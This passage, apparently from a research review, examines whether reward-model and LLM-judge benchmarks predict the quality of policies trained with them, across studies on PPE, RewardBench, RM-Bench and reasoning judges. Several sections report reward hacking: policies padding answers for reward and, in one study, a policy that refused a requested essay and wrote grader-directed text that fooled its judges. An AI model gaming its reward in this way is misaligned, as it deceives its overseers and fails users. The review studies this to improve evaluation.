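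A developer choosing among only the other seven by accuracy on PPE's human votes would have picked Skywork's Llama model, at 62.4%, but its policy did no better than the starting one. InternLM2-7B-Reward was 0.3 points less accurate and produced the best policy of the seven. OffsetBias's policy also did well, although OffsetBias was less accurate than a rule that always prefers the longer answer.

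The correlation between accuracy on the MATH problems and the Arena scores falls less, from about 0.75 with all nine reward models to 0.58 without the Athene pair. MATH accuracy would also have identified InternLM2-7B-Reward as the best of the remaining seven. This pattern was found by looking back at seven data points, so it would need testing on other reward models before anyone relied on it.

Unlike RewardBench, PPE identified the best reward model in the trial. There is much weaker evidence that PPE can rank good but unexceptional reward models.

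### The same prompts, the same kind of voter

PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench because its human votes come from Chatbot Arena, as did the votes that decided the outcome. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena conversations that PPE draws on. Frick and colleagues kept the MMLU-Pro and MATH training questions separate from those in PPE, but they don't describe doing the same for the Arena prompts.

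This is a strength for a company that wants to please Arena-like users, since the benchmark tests agreement with similar people on similar requests. For the same reason, the trial can't show how well PPE would predict the quality of, say, a medical assistant whose answers doctors assess.

Visitors also respond to how an answer looks. LMArena had already found that its ranking of chat models changed when it controlled for length and Markdown formatting. In PPE, Nemotron agreed most often of the nine reward models with voters who preferred the shorter answer (63%), yet its policy came last. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with them least often (46%), and its policy came third. This could mean that some policies won votes by writing longer answers.

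To estimate how much of a policy's success comes from length and formatting, Frick and colleagues added both to the Bradley-Terry model. The best policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32, so length and formatting explain only about a sixth of its gain. The top five policies stayed in the same order. The adjustment doesn't cover other ways of pleasing a reader, such as flattery or a confident tone, and most users probably don't check whether a plausible answer is true.

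### How far the result extends

All nine policies started from the same model, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can change with the starting policy. Frick and colleagues say their results are specific to this starting model and to DPO. They expect that online methods such as PPO, which carry more risk of overoptimization, may need different qualities in a reward model, and they think their best-of-k measures might be more useful for those methods than they were for DPO.

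They also trained just one policy with each reward model. The intervals in the table reflect how many people voted, but not how much a policy would change if retrained with a different random seed. Some of the 31-point gap between the two InternLM2 policies could be due to the choice of seed.

No policy in this trial was trained on labels from judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both agreed with PPE's voters more often than Athene-RM-70B did, at least with the better of two prompts, but it is unknown whether their higher accuracy would have produced a better policy.

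### No clear replication with human voters

No later study seems to have repeated the trial by training a policy with each of several reward models and having people vote on the policies.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains policies with its own reward models and with earlier ones of similar size, and reports that its own produce better policies. But it compares the policies on automatic tests such as Arena-Hard and WildBench. It uses human judgments only to check the reward models, and the best one agreed with people 81% of the time.

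Shang and colleagues trained four starting models with a range of reward models and repeated most runs three times, which addresses two weaknesses of the PPE trial. But a gold reward model or a GPT judge assessed the policies, so their results don't measure human preferences.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses human voters, but only to compare a single RL-trained policy with the model it started from. The majority of annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. For a majority of four language-model judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. Ties were more common among the human votes, but excluding them, people chose the trained policy 85% of the time and the judges 83%. This gives some support to using judges as a cheaper substitute for voters when a policy has clearly improved. However,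 the test was small, the annotators weren't experts, and distinguishing nine policies that lie within 44 Arena points of each other is much harder.

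## Online RL runs with scalar reward models

In online RL, the reward model scores the policy's new responses throughout training, which it did not do in Frick and colleagues' DPO trial. Several teams have trained policies this way with reward models built from real preference data, then tested the policies on ordinary language-model benchmarks. Reward models that scored very low on reward model benchmarks usually produced poor policies. Among decent reward models, a higher score did little to predict a better policy, and higher-scoring models sometimes produced worse ones.

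### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They built four reward models from Tülu 2, an open family of chat models. The reward models came in two sizes, and each size had one version trained on UltraFeedback alone and another trained on UltraFeedback plus five other preference datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on the same prompts.

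| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All four reward models raised the policy's average over 11 tests from a starting value of 56.8. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, but the order hardly matters, because a 19-point gap on RewardBench corresponded to a gap of about one point between policies. Most of the best policy's advantage came from GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

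The training prompts affected how much a better reward model could help. When Ivison and colleagues trained on questions from GSM8K's training set, the large reward models clearly improved the policy's maths, and the best result rose from 46% to 62%. The small reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. An average over 11 tests can therefore obscure a difference between reward models that appears only on certain prompts.

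Changing the prompts could also hurt the policy far more than changing the reward model. A Llama 3 8B policy trained on UltraFeedback prompts with a 70B reward model reached an average score of 65.8. With maths and code prompts added, it ended at 58.9, below its starting score of 61.3. That was a single run, and something else may have gone wrong, but Ivison and colleagues also found no overall benefit from the mixed prompts with the older policy.

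### RM-Bench's check on four policies

Liu, Yao and colleagues used four other PPO policies from the same project to test whether RM-Bench predicts policy quality. Each policy's reward model was trained on a different dataset. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

The p-values that Liu, Yao and colleagues report (0.07 and 0.51) match a sample of 12 points, which four reward models in three domains would give. Twelve points from four training runs are too few to show that RM-Bench predicts better than RewardBench. They also used accuracy on the hard comparisons for maths and safety, but on the normal ones for code. Their explanation, that code tends to come in one style, is reasonable, but each choice like this makes a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance.

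The picture is less clear if you compare RM-Bench averages with the policies' averages over all 11 of Ivison and colleagues' tests:

| Reward model's training data | RM-Bench | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.9 | 57.3 |
| Nectar (synthetic comparisons) | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 52.2 | 55.9 |

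The reward model with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the worst policy, which was slightly worse than the starting policy. But the best policy came from the reward model with the third-highest score.

RM-Bench may be more useful for predicting how much a policy relies on length and formatting to score well. Reward models that did better on its hard chat comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, produced policies whose Arena-Hard scores depended less on these features. This comparison also covered only four policies, but the result is easy to explain, because training with a reward model that overrates long or heavily formatted answers encourages the policy to produce them.

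### Seventeen reward models, one starting policy

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test for RewardBench 2. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models and prompts from Tulu's preference data. All 17 used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers makes PPO harder to implement. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averages 60.3.

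In the table, "Tulu SFT" is the starting policy, "Tulu RL" is that policy after all of Tulu's post-training, and "Llama Instruct" is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
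| Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
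| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The lowest RewardBench 2 scores predicted poor results. Training with a reward model that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing left the policy's performance unchanged, and training with one that scored far below 25% made the policy much worse.

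Nine reward models were built on a Tulu model and trained on data that included Tulu's. They scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about level with Tulu 3 8B DPO. Most of the variation among those policies may be due to chance. Two pairs of reward models in the study have identical listed settings, so they presumably differ only in random seed, yet their policies' scores differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points.

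Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found for each reward model across several training settings. These results show what a careful developer could get from each reward model, but they can hide damage that a reward model would have done to the policy with longer training. The nine reward models might look less equal in a project limited to one run.

The other five reward models had high scores but produced worse policies. The three built on Llama Instruct took the top three places on RewardBench 2, but none of their policies scored above 56.4. A developer who chose the top-ranked reward model would have gained 0.4 points over the starting policy, compared with 6.6 points from the reward model that produced the best policy.

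The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the policy's score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. Other benchmarks would not have helped, because RewardBench, RM-Bench and the part of PPE with checkable answers also rank the three Llama-based reward models first.

### Why a mismatched reward model might fail

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch. The first is between the policy and the model that the reward model was built on. The second, which applies to the two reward models trained only on Skywork's data, is between the prompts in that data and those used in PPO.

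The training data doesn't seem to explain the effect of the underlying model. When trained on Skywork's and Tulu's combined data with the same settings, a reward model built on Tulu SFT led to a policy score of 60.4, while the two built on Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their post-training.

The study doesn't establish how the mismatch causes harm. In the best-of-16 column, the Llama-based reward models were better than all the others at choosing among 16 responses from the same starting policy, so they evidently had no special difficulty ranking what the policy wrote at the start. The problem more likely lies in the size of their score gaps, or in how they score the responses that the policy writes later.

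The policies trained with mismatched reward models may have been worse because the KL penalty didn't suit those models' score gaps. Malik and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, then tried 0.0325 with the mismatched reward models, and the policies were still worse. A small error in the penalty is therefore an unlikely cause, but a large one is still possible, because the second coefficient is only about a third lower than the first and reward models can differ in scale by much more than that.

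A Llama-based reward model's preference for Llama's text could push the policy's later responses towards Llama's phrasing without necessarily improving them. This preference is weak when the reward model only ranks existing responses, but PPO could strengthen its effect by rewarding the same phrasing thousands of times.

The Skywork results may be due to a lack of training text similar to the policy's. Tulu's preference data includes responses from Tulu SFT itself, so reward models trained on it had examples of such text, while those trained only on Skywork's data did not. This can't be the full explanation, because the Llama-based reward model trained only on Tulu's data also did badly.

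The evidence for the effect of the underlying model comes from three reward models, all derived from Llama Instruct, and one policy. The effect is consistent with Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. But the reward model and policy don't always need to share a lineage, since Razin and colleagues improved Pythia policies with reward models built on Llama and Gemma, at least as measured by their gold model.

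Malik and colleagues advise copying the top reward model's recipe. For someone training Tulu SFT, this means applying the data and settings behind the leading Llama-based reward model to Tulu SFT. In their study, doing so would have lowered the RewardBench 2 score by about five points and improved the final policy by about six.

### A small reward model that taught long answers

Reward models can also differ in how easily a policy exploits them. In December 2025, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, described how NVIDIA trained a set of reasoning models. They built reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, using 82,000 preference pairs. The RewardBench scores rose steadily with size:

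- 7B: 92.0%
- 14B: 93.2%
- 32B: 93.6%
- 72B: 95.2%

They used these reward models to train an earlier NVIDIA model with 7 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard after an adjustment for length and formatting. The policy trained with the 7B reward model did much worse with this adjustment than without it because, as its training curves showed, it was raising its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72B reward model, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about three points higher on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. Results on code differed by less than a point.

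Wang and colleagues conclude that RewardBench is a useful but imperfect proxy for policy quality. Low-scoring reward models typically gave poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily give the best. They think differences between scores above 90% are too small to matter, and that weaknesses such as a bias towards length matter more.

The 72B model came first on both measures, so their size comparison isn't a case where RewardBench ranked the wrong model first, but it does show that a small gap on the benchmark can go with a large difference in behaviour. The smallest and largest reward models are three points apart. That gap may be bigger than it looks, because it means the higher-scoring model makes about 40% fewer errors, but a developer couldn't tell from the two scores that one policy would pad its answers.

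The large reward model did better partly because it needed less tuning. With the 7B reward model and a KL penalty, the best checkpoint came after 350 steps, before training collapsed. Changing how the loss averages over responses and limiting extreme rewards moved the best checkpoint to step 950 and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, leaving out all these measures worked slightly better than using them. Comparing reward models under the same settings can therefore make a weaker one look worse than it would after tuning. But tuning didn't remove the 7B model's bias. Limiting extreme rewards raised the plain ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the adjusted score by 0.8.

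Even with the 72B reward model, prompts unlike those in its training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team reused prompts from that data. They also removed maths prompts, after finding that these lowered the policy's AIME 2025 score by two points. The final policies, built on Qwen3 base models, improved a great deal with a reward model built on Qwen2.5 Instruct. This is further evidence that a difference in lineage between policy and reward model isn't always a problem, though here the team had taken care to avoid a mismatch in prompts.

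The training improved the policy's chat but made it worse at following exact instructions. One 8B policy's ArenaHard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1, while its IFEval score fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. The reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like, which can conflict with rules such as a word limit. RewardBench has no section on precise instructions, so the reward model's 95% score on it could not have predicted this drop. NVIDIA fixed the problem in a later stage of training, using programs to check whether responses followed the rules.

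### A near-random reward model in second place

The rule that a low score predicts a bad policy also has an exception. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that mattered to the person who asked it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated both highly for general quality, so a reward model has to score them on how well they match what the person wanted.

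To check the benchmark, they used six public reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, with PPO and no KL penalty. A larger Qwen model then judged how well the policy's answers covered each person's points. The starting policy scored 13.6 out of 100. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
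|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and PPO rank is 0.37. Ma and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on two earlier personalised test sets, which reach 0.03 and 0.14. The correlation is still low, and with six reward models a random order would do at least as well about one time in four. They also report 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Putting the right reward model first contributes about 0.67 to that score, however the other five are ordered.

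The low correlation comes almost entirely from InternLM2 1.8B, which scored barely above chance on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation would be 0.9. It was also weak in another test, where Shang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% on RewardBench 2 examples labelled by ArmoRM, compared with 71% for Skywork's 4B model.

One possible reason is that the benchmark's answers come from Gemini 3 Flash, while the policy has only half a billion parameters, and choosing between two polished answers is a different task from choosing between two clumsy ones. Best-of-16, which used the policy's own answers, ranked the six reward models almost exactly as PPO did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. That makes it a promising low-compute test to run on one's own policy. It isn't a safe substitute for a training run, though, because Malik and colleagues'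 Llama-based reward models came first in best-of-16 and did badly in PPO.

Some of the PPO runs also seem to have failed. With Skywork's 8B reward model, the policy scored 36.1 on lifestyle questions but 4.3 on arts and 2.2 on society, far below where it started. Training without a KL penalty may have made such failures more likely. The paper's confidence intervals cover the reward models' benchmark accuracy, and don't show how much the policies would vary across repeated training runs.

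### Choosing among reward models that are good enough

Together, these runs support using a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but not to pick the best of the good ones. In Malik and colleagues' study, a well-matched reward model became good enough at a score somewhere between 41% and 50% on RewardBench 2. The leading public reward models score above 70%, so a minimum like this rarely helps a developer choose between serious candidates. How well a reward model fits the policy and prompts, and how easily the policy can exploit it, probably matter more.

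The final RL stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training report from September 2026, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2. The team first ran the reward model on the chosen and rejected responses in several datasets. They decided against using prompts with detailed instructions or prompts for multi-step tasks with tools, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met complex requirements. Its RewardBench 2 score for precise instructions, only 50.0% compared with 96.4% for focus, had already shown this weakness and was more useful here than the average.

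*Rufus-Air* also warns that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response. The team subtracted a penalty from positive scores when responses were too long. During training, they tracked response length alongside the reward model's score on separate Arena-Hard prompts. A rising score on these prompts can show that the policy hasn't merely memorised its training prompts, but if the reward model overrates something in training, it will probably overrate it here too. Detecting this requires a measure that doesn't come from the same reward model, such as the length-adjusted Arena-Hard scores that revealed the problem with NVIDIA's 7B model.

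## Online RL runs with language-model judges

Several teams tested language-model judges as the source of reward in 2026. Unlike scalar reward models, judges can write reasons for their verdicts, so researchers could also check why a judge preferred one response to another. Benchmark accuracy was again an unreliable predictor of policy quality. But most of these studies used another language model to evaluate the policy, which makes the results harder to trust.

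### Equal accuracy, opposite results

In February 2026, Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and the other was RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging.

| Accuracy on | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Human preferences in PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |

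Each judge provided the reward for training Qwen3-8B with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its response was longer than the other one by more than a set limit (40% to 60%, depending on the length), so that it couldn't win by padding.

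The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following, but with RRM-32B the policy's average on those tests collapsed. Lai and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so chance may have played a part. Still, a developer could not have predicted the collapse with RRM-32B from the three accuracy scores.

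### Right verdict, wrong reason

Lai and colleagues think the judges differed in their reasons. In one of their examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user on the physiology of anxiety. A judge picks the sympathetic response, which is correct, but only because the list is easy to scan. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and they measure it as a share of the judge's correct verdicts:

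$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right verdict and a wrong reason}}{\text{pairs with the right verdict}}$$

On HelpSteer3, the rate was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B also did worse on RewardBench 2 (36.7% against 20.1%) and on PPE (62.4% against 36.9%).

A judge's bad reasons can reveal a rule that works on the benchmark but fails in training, even though the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose that in 75% of a benchmark's pairs, the better response is the one with a list. A judge that always picks the response with a list would score 75%, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to put everything in a list.

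Lai and colleagues also define a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. It equals accuracy multiplied by (1 − S-Corr), so on HelpSteer3 it is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the judges they used for training, fidelity predicted the policy's average score on eight tests far better than accuracy did. The lower half of the table leaves out RRM-32B and uses their published scores for the other six judges.

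| Correlation with the policy's average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, all seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Much of accuracy's apparent failure to predict policy quality therefore comes from one judge. Among the other six, all versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy predicted policy quality fairly well. Fidelity still predicted it better, but six closely related judges are not enough to tell by how much.

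The fidelity scores also depend on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote the reference reason for each pair, either by summarising human comments (HelpSteer3) or by justifying a label it had been given (the other two benchmarks), and then checked whether each judge's reason covered the same points. When people repeated this check on 53 cases, Gemini's results matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. However, all 53 cases were verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, and people didn't check the reference reasons that Gemini wrote without human comments. As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested (1.6% to 5.6%), but its reasons were being compared with references it had written itself. A high fidelity score may therefore partly reflect how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's.

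### Training judges on their reasons

If bad reasons lead to bad policies, training judges to give better reasons should help. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges in two ways, rewarding either every correct verdict or only correct verdicts whose reasons a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, approved. They then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The column for checkable tests averages results on five tests with checkable answers, and the column for model-graded tests averages results on three tests graded by a language model.

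| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | S-Corr | Checkable tests | Model-graded tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
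| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the judge trained on reasons produced the best policy. Training on verdicts alone made the Qwen3-14B judge more accurate on HelpSteer3 but made its reasons worse, and the policy trained with it hardly improved.

All of the gains came from tests graded by language models. On the tests with checkable answers, every policy scored slightly lower than it did before training. Lai and colleagues attribute this drop to a known side effect of preference training, which can weaken maths and code while improving chat. They may be right, but these results don't show whether the policies got better at chat or only at getting high scores from the judges.

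*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards judges for giving reasons consistent with human critiques, as well as for their verdicts. A policy trained with the resulting judge did 7% better on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts than one trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested this method against one of their own. Their method gives partial credit for reasons. One model lists the points that a good critique of a pair should make, and another checks whether the judge's critique gets each point right, leaves it out or gets it wrong. With $m$ points right, $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the critique's score is

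$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If a critique gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong, $q$ is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. The models learn which points matter from 12,000 human critiques, then apply this to 48,000 pairs that have only a preference label.

The researchers trained four judges from Gemma 3 12B and used each as the reward for 100 steps of GRPO on a small policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

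| How the judge was trained | Average on seven judge benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (starting policy) | | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Consistency with human critiques | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Similarity to human critiques | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

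Here the judge with the best benchmark average also produced the best policy on all three tests. One of these, IFEval, uses a program to check whether responses followed the instructions, so the policy couldn't have gained there by appealing to a judge's biases. The IFEval gain is small, at 2.2 points, or about 12 of 541 prompts, and Li, Wang and colleagues give no error bars.

The other three judges score within a point of each other on the benchmarks, and their policies are about equally close. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* did slightly worse than training on verdicts alone, although it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. EnGRICH improved both the judge's accuracy and its critiques, so the experiment can't show which improvement helped the policy.

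Few developers of new judges test them even this much. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls separate GRPO runs the strongest test of a judge, but uses a knockout tournament among eight responses because the GRPO test would require several training runs.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also reason at length before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether training against such judges produces better policies. In its simulation, GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, was the gold-standard judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then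 went through RL.

The researchers used each judge to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. To avoid ties, they took an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each one. Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores told a different story:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
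|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

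Agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect, 0 is chance), did not predict how the gold judge scored the resulting policies. The 14B judge without reasoning had higher agreement than the 4B judge with copied reasoning, but the gold judge scored its final policies much lower. The two kinds of 4B reasoning judge differed in agreement by less than a point. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gold-judge scores but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

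Liu, Yu and colleagues read roughly 100 responses from the best-scoring policy and found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text aimed at the grader that made an unhelpful response look like the correct one. For example, when a user asked for an essay on personal habits, it declined to write one. The gold judge's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably when the policy learned to do this.

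The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but couldn't get it to catch the trick, which also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. The two Qwen policies trained in the same way didn't do as well. Training with judges that compared responses directly gave the same overall result as training with judges that scored them one at a time, but took about six times as long.

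The policies had exploited their judges whether their gold-judge scores fell or rose, but only a fall in those scores revealed the exploitation. Training the small judge to copy the gold judge's reasoning may also have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so that the same outputs earned undeserved high scores from both.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the opposite ranking. It trains policies for creative writing with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses and the judge labels them. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. But training with judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings.

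Training raised a 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the untrained judge finished at 542. Some half-trained judges also produced better policies than fully trained judges that were more accurate.

The two studies' results may have the same explanation. The reasoning judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* were trained on verdicts alone, and such judges also failed in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the most successful judges had learned to answer the way the gold judge did. Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before answering, and so did the judges trained to imitate it. In the other study, the gold judge for creative writing answered immediately, and judges trained to do the same performed better. If this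 similarity to the gold judge explains both results, neither study shows which kind of judge leads to better writing. A check with a different grader was inconclusive.

### Ratings, ties and the order of the critique

The form of a judge's verdict can affect training even when the judge stays the same. In September 2026, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared several ways of asking a judge whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric. It used GRPO to train very small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) to answer medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results.

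Letting the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 gave a better policy than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least 10 wins 23% of the time, and many of the differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The result was clearer with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, where ratings gave the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

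Ratings weren't more accurate than true/false verdicts overall. With GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate in all four settings, measured against three stronger models. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because only ratings earn partial credit for being close.

The advantage of ratings is probably that they leave fewer ties. Suppose a criterion requires a response to include when to see a doctor and why. One response includes only when, and another includes neither. Both fail a true/false test, but a judge using ratings might give them 5 and 0.

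The study measures ties with the tie rate, which is the share of response pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. In its example of eight responses, six with the same score, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, so the tie rate is 53.6%. Uniform scores are also useless when the reward combines them with a test of whether a solution works. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that they then add nothing to the test's ranking.

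Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings and the uniformity rate in seven. Asking the judge about every criterion in a single call usually raised these rates. In one setting with the 3B judge, it raised the tie rate from 26% to 64% and the uniformity rate from 3% to 34%, and the policy got worse on both of its tests. Single calls did better in only six of the 16 comparisons, although they need far less computation.

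But ties don't fully account for differences in policy quality. The judge could also explain its verdict before giving it, afterwards, or not at all. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 cases, even though it left more ties than explaining first in six of eight settings. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without explaining its verdicts, its tie rate was 69% and 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 35% and 6% when it explained first, yet the two policies scored almost the same.

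The study suggests that writing a poor critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. That would explain why putting the verdict first helped the 3B judge most. It can't explain why verdicts followed by critiques did better than verdicts alone, because a critique written after the verdict can't change it. That difference must come from the instructions or from chance.

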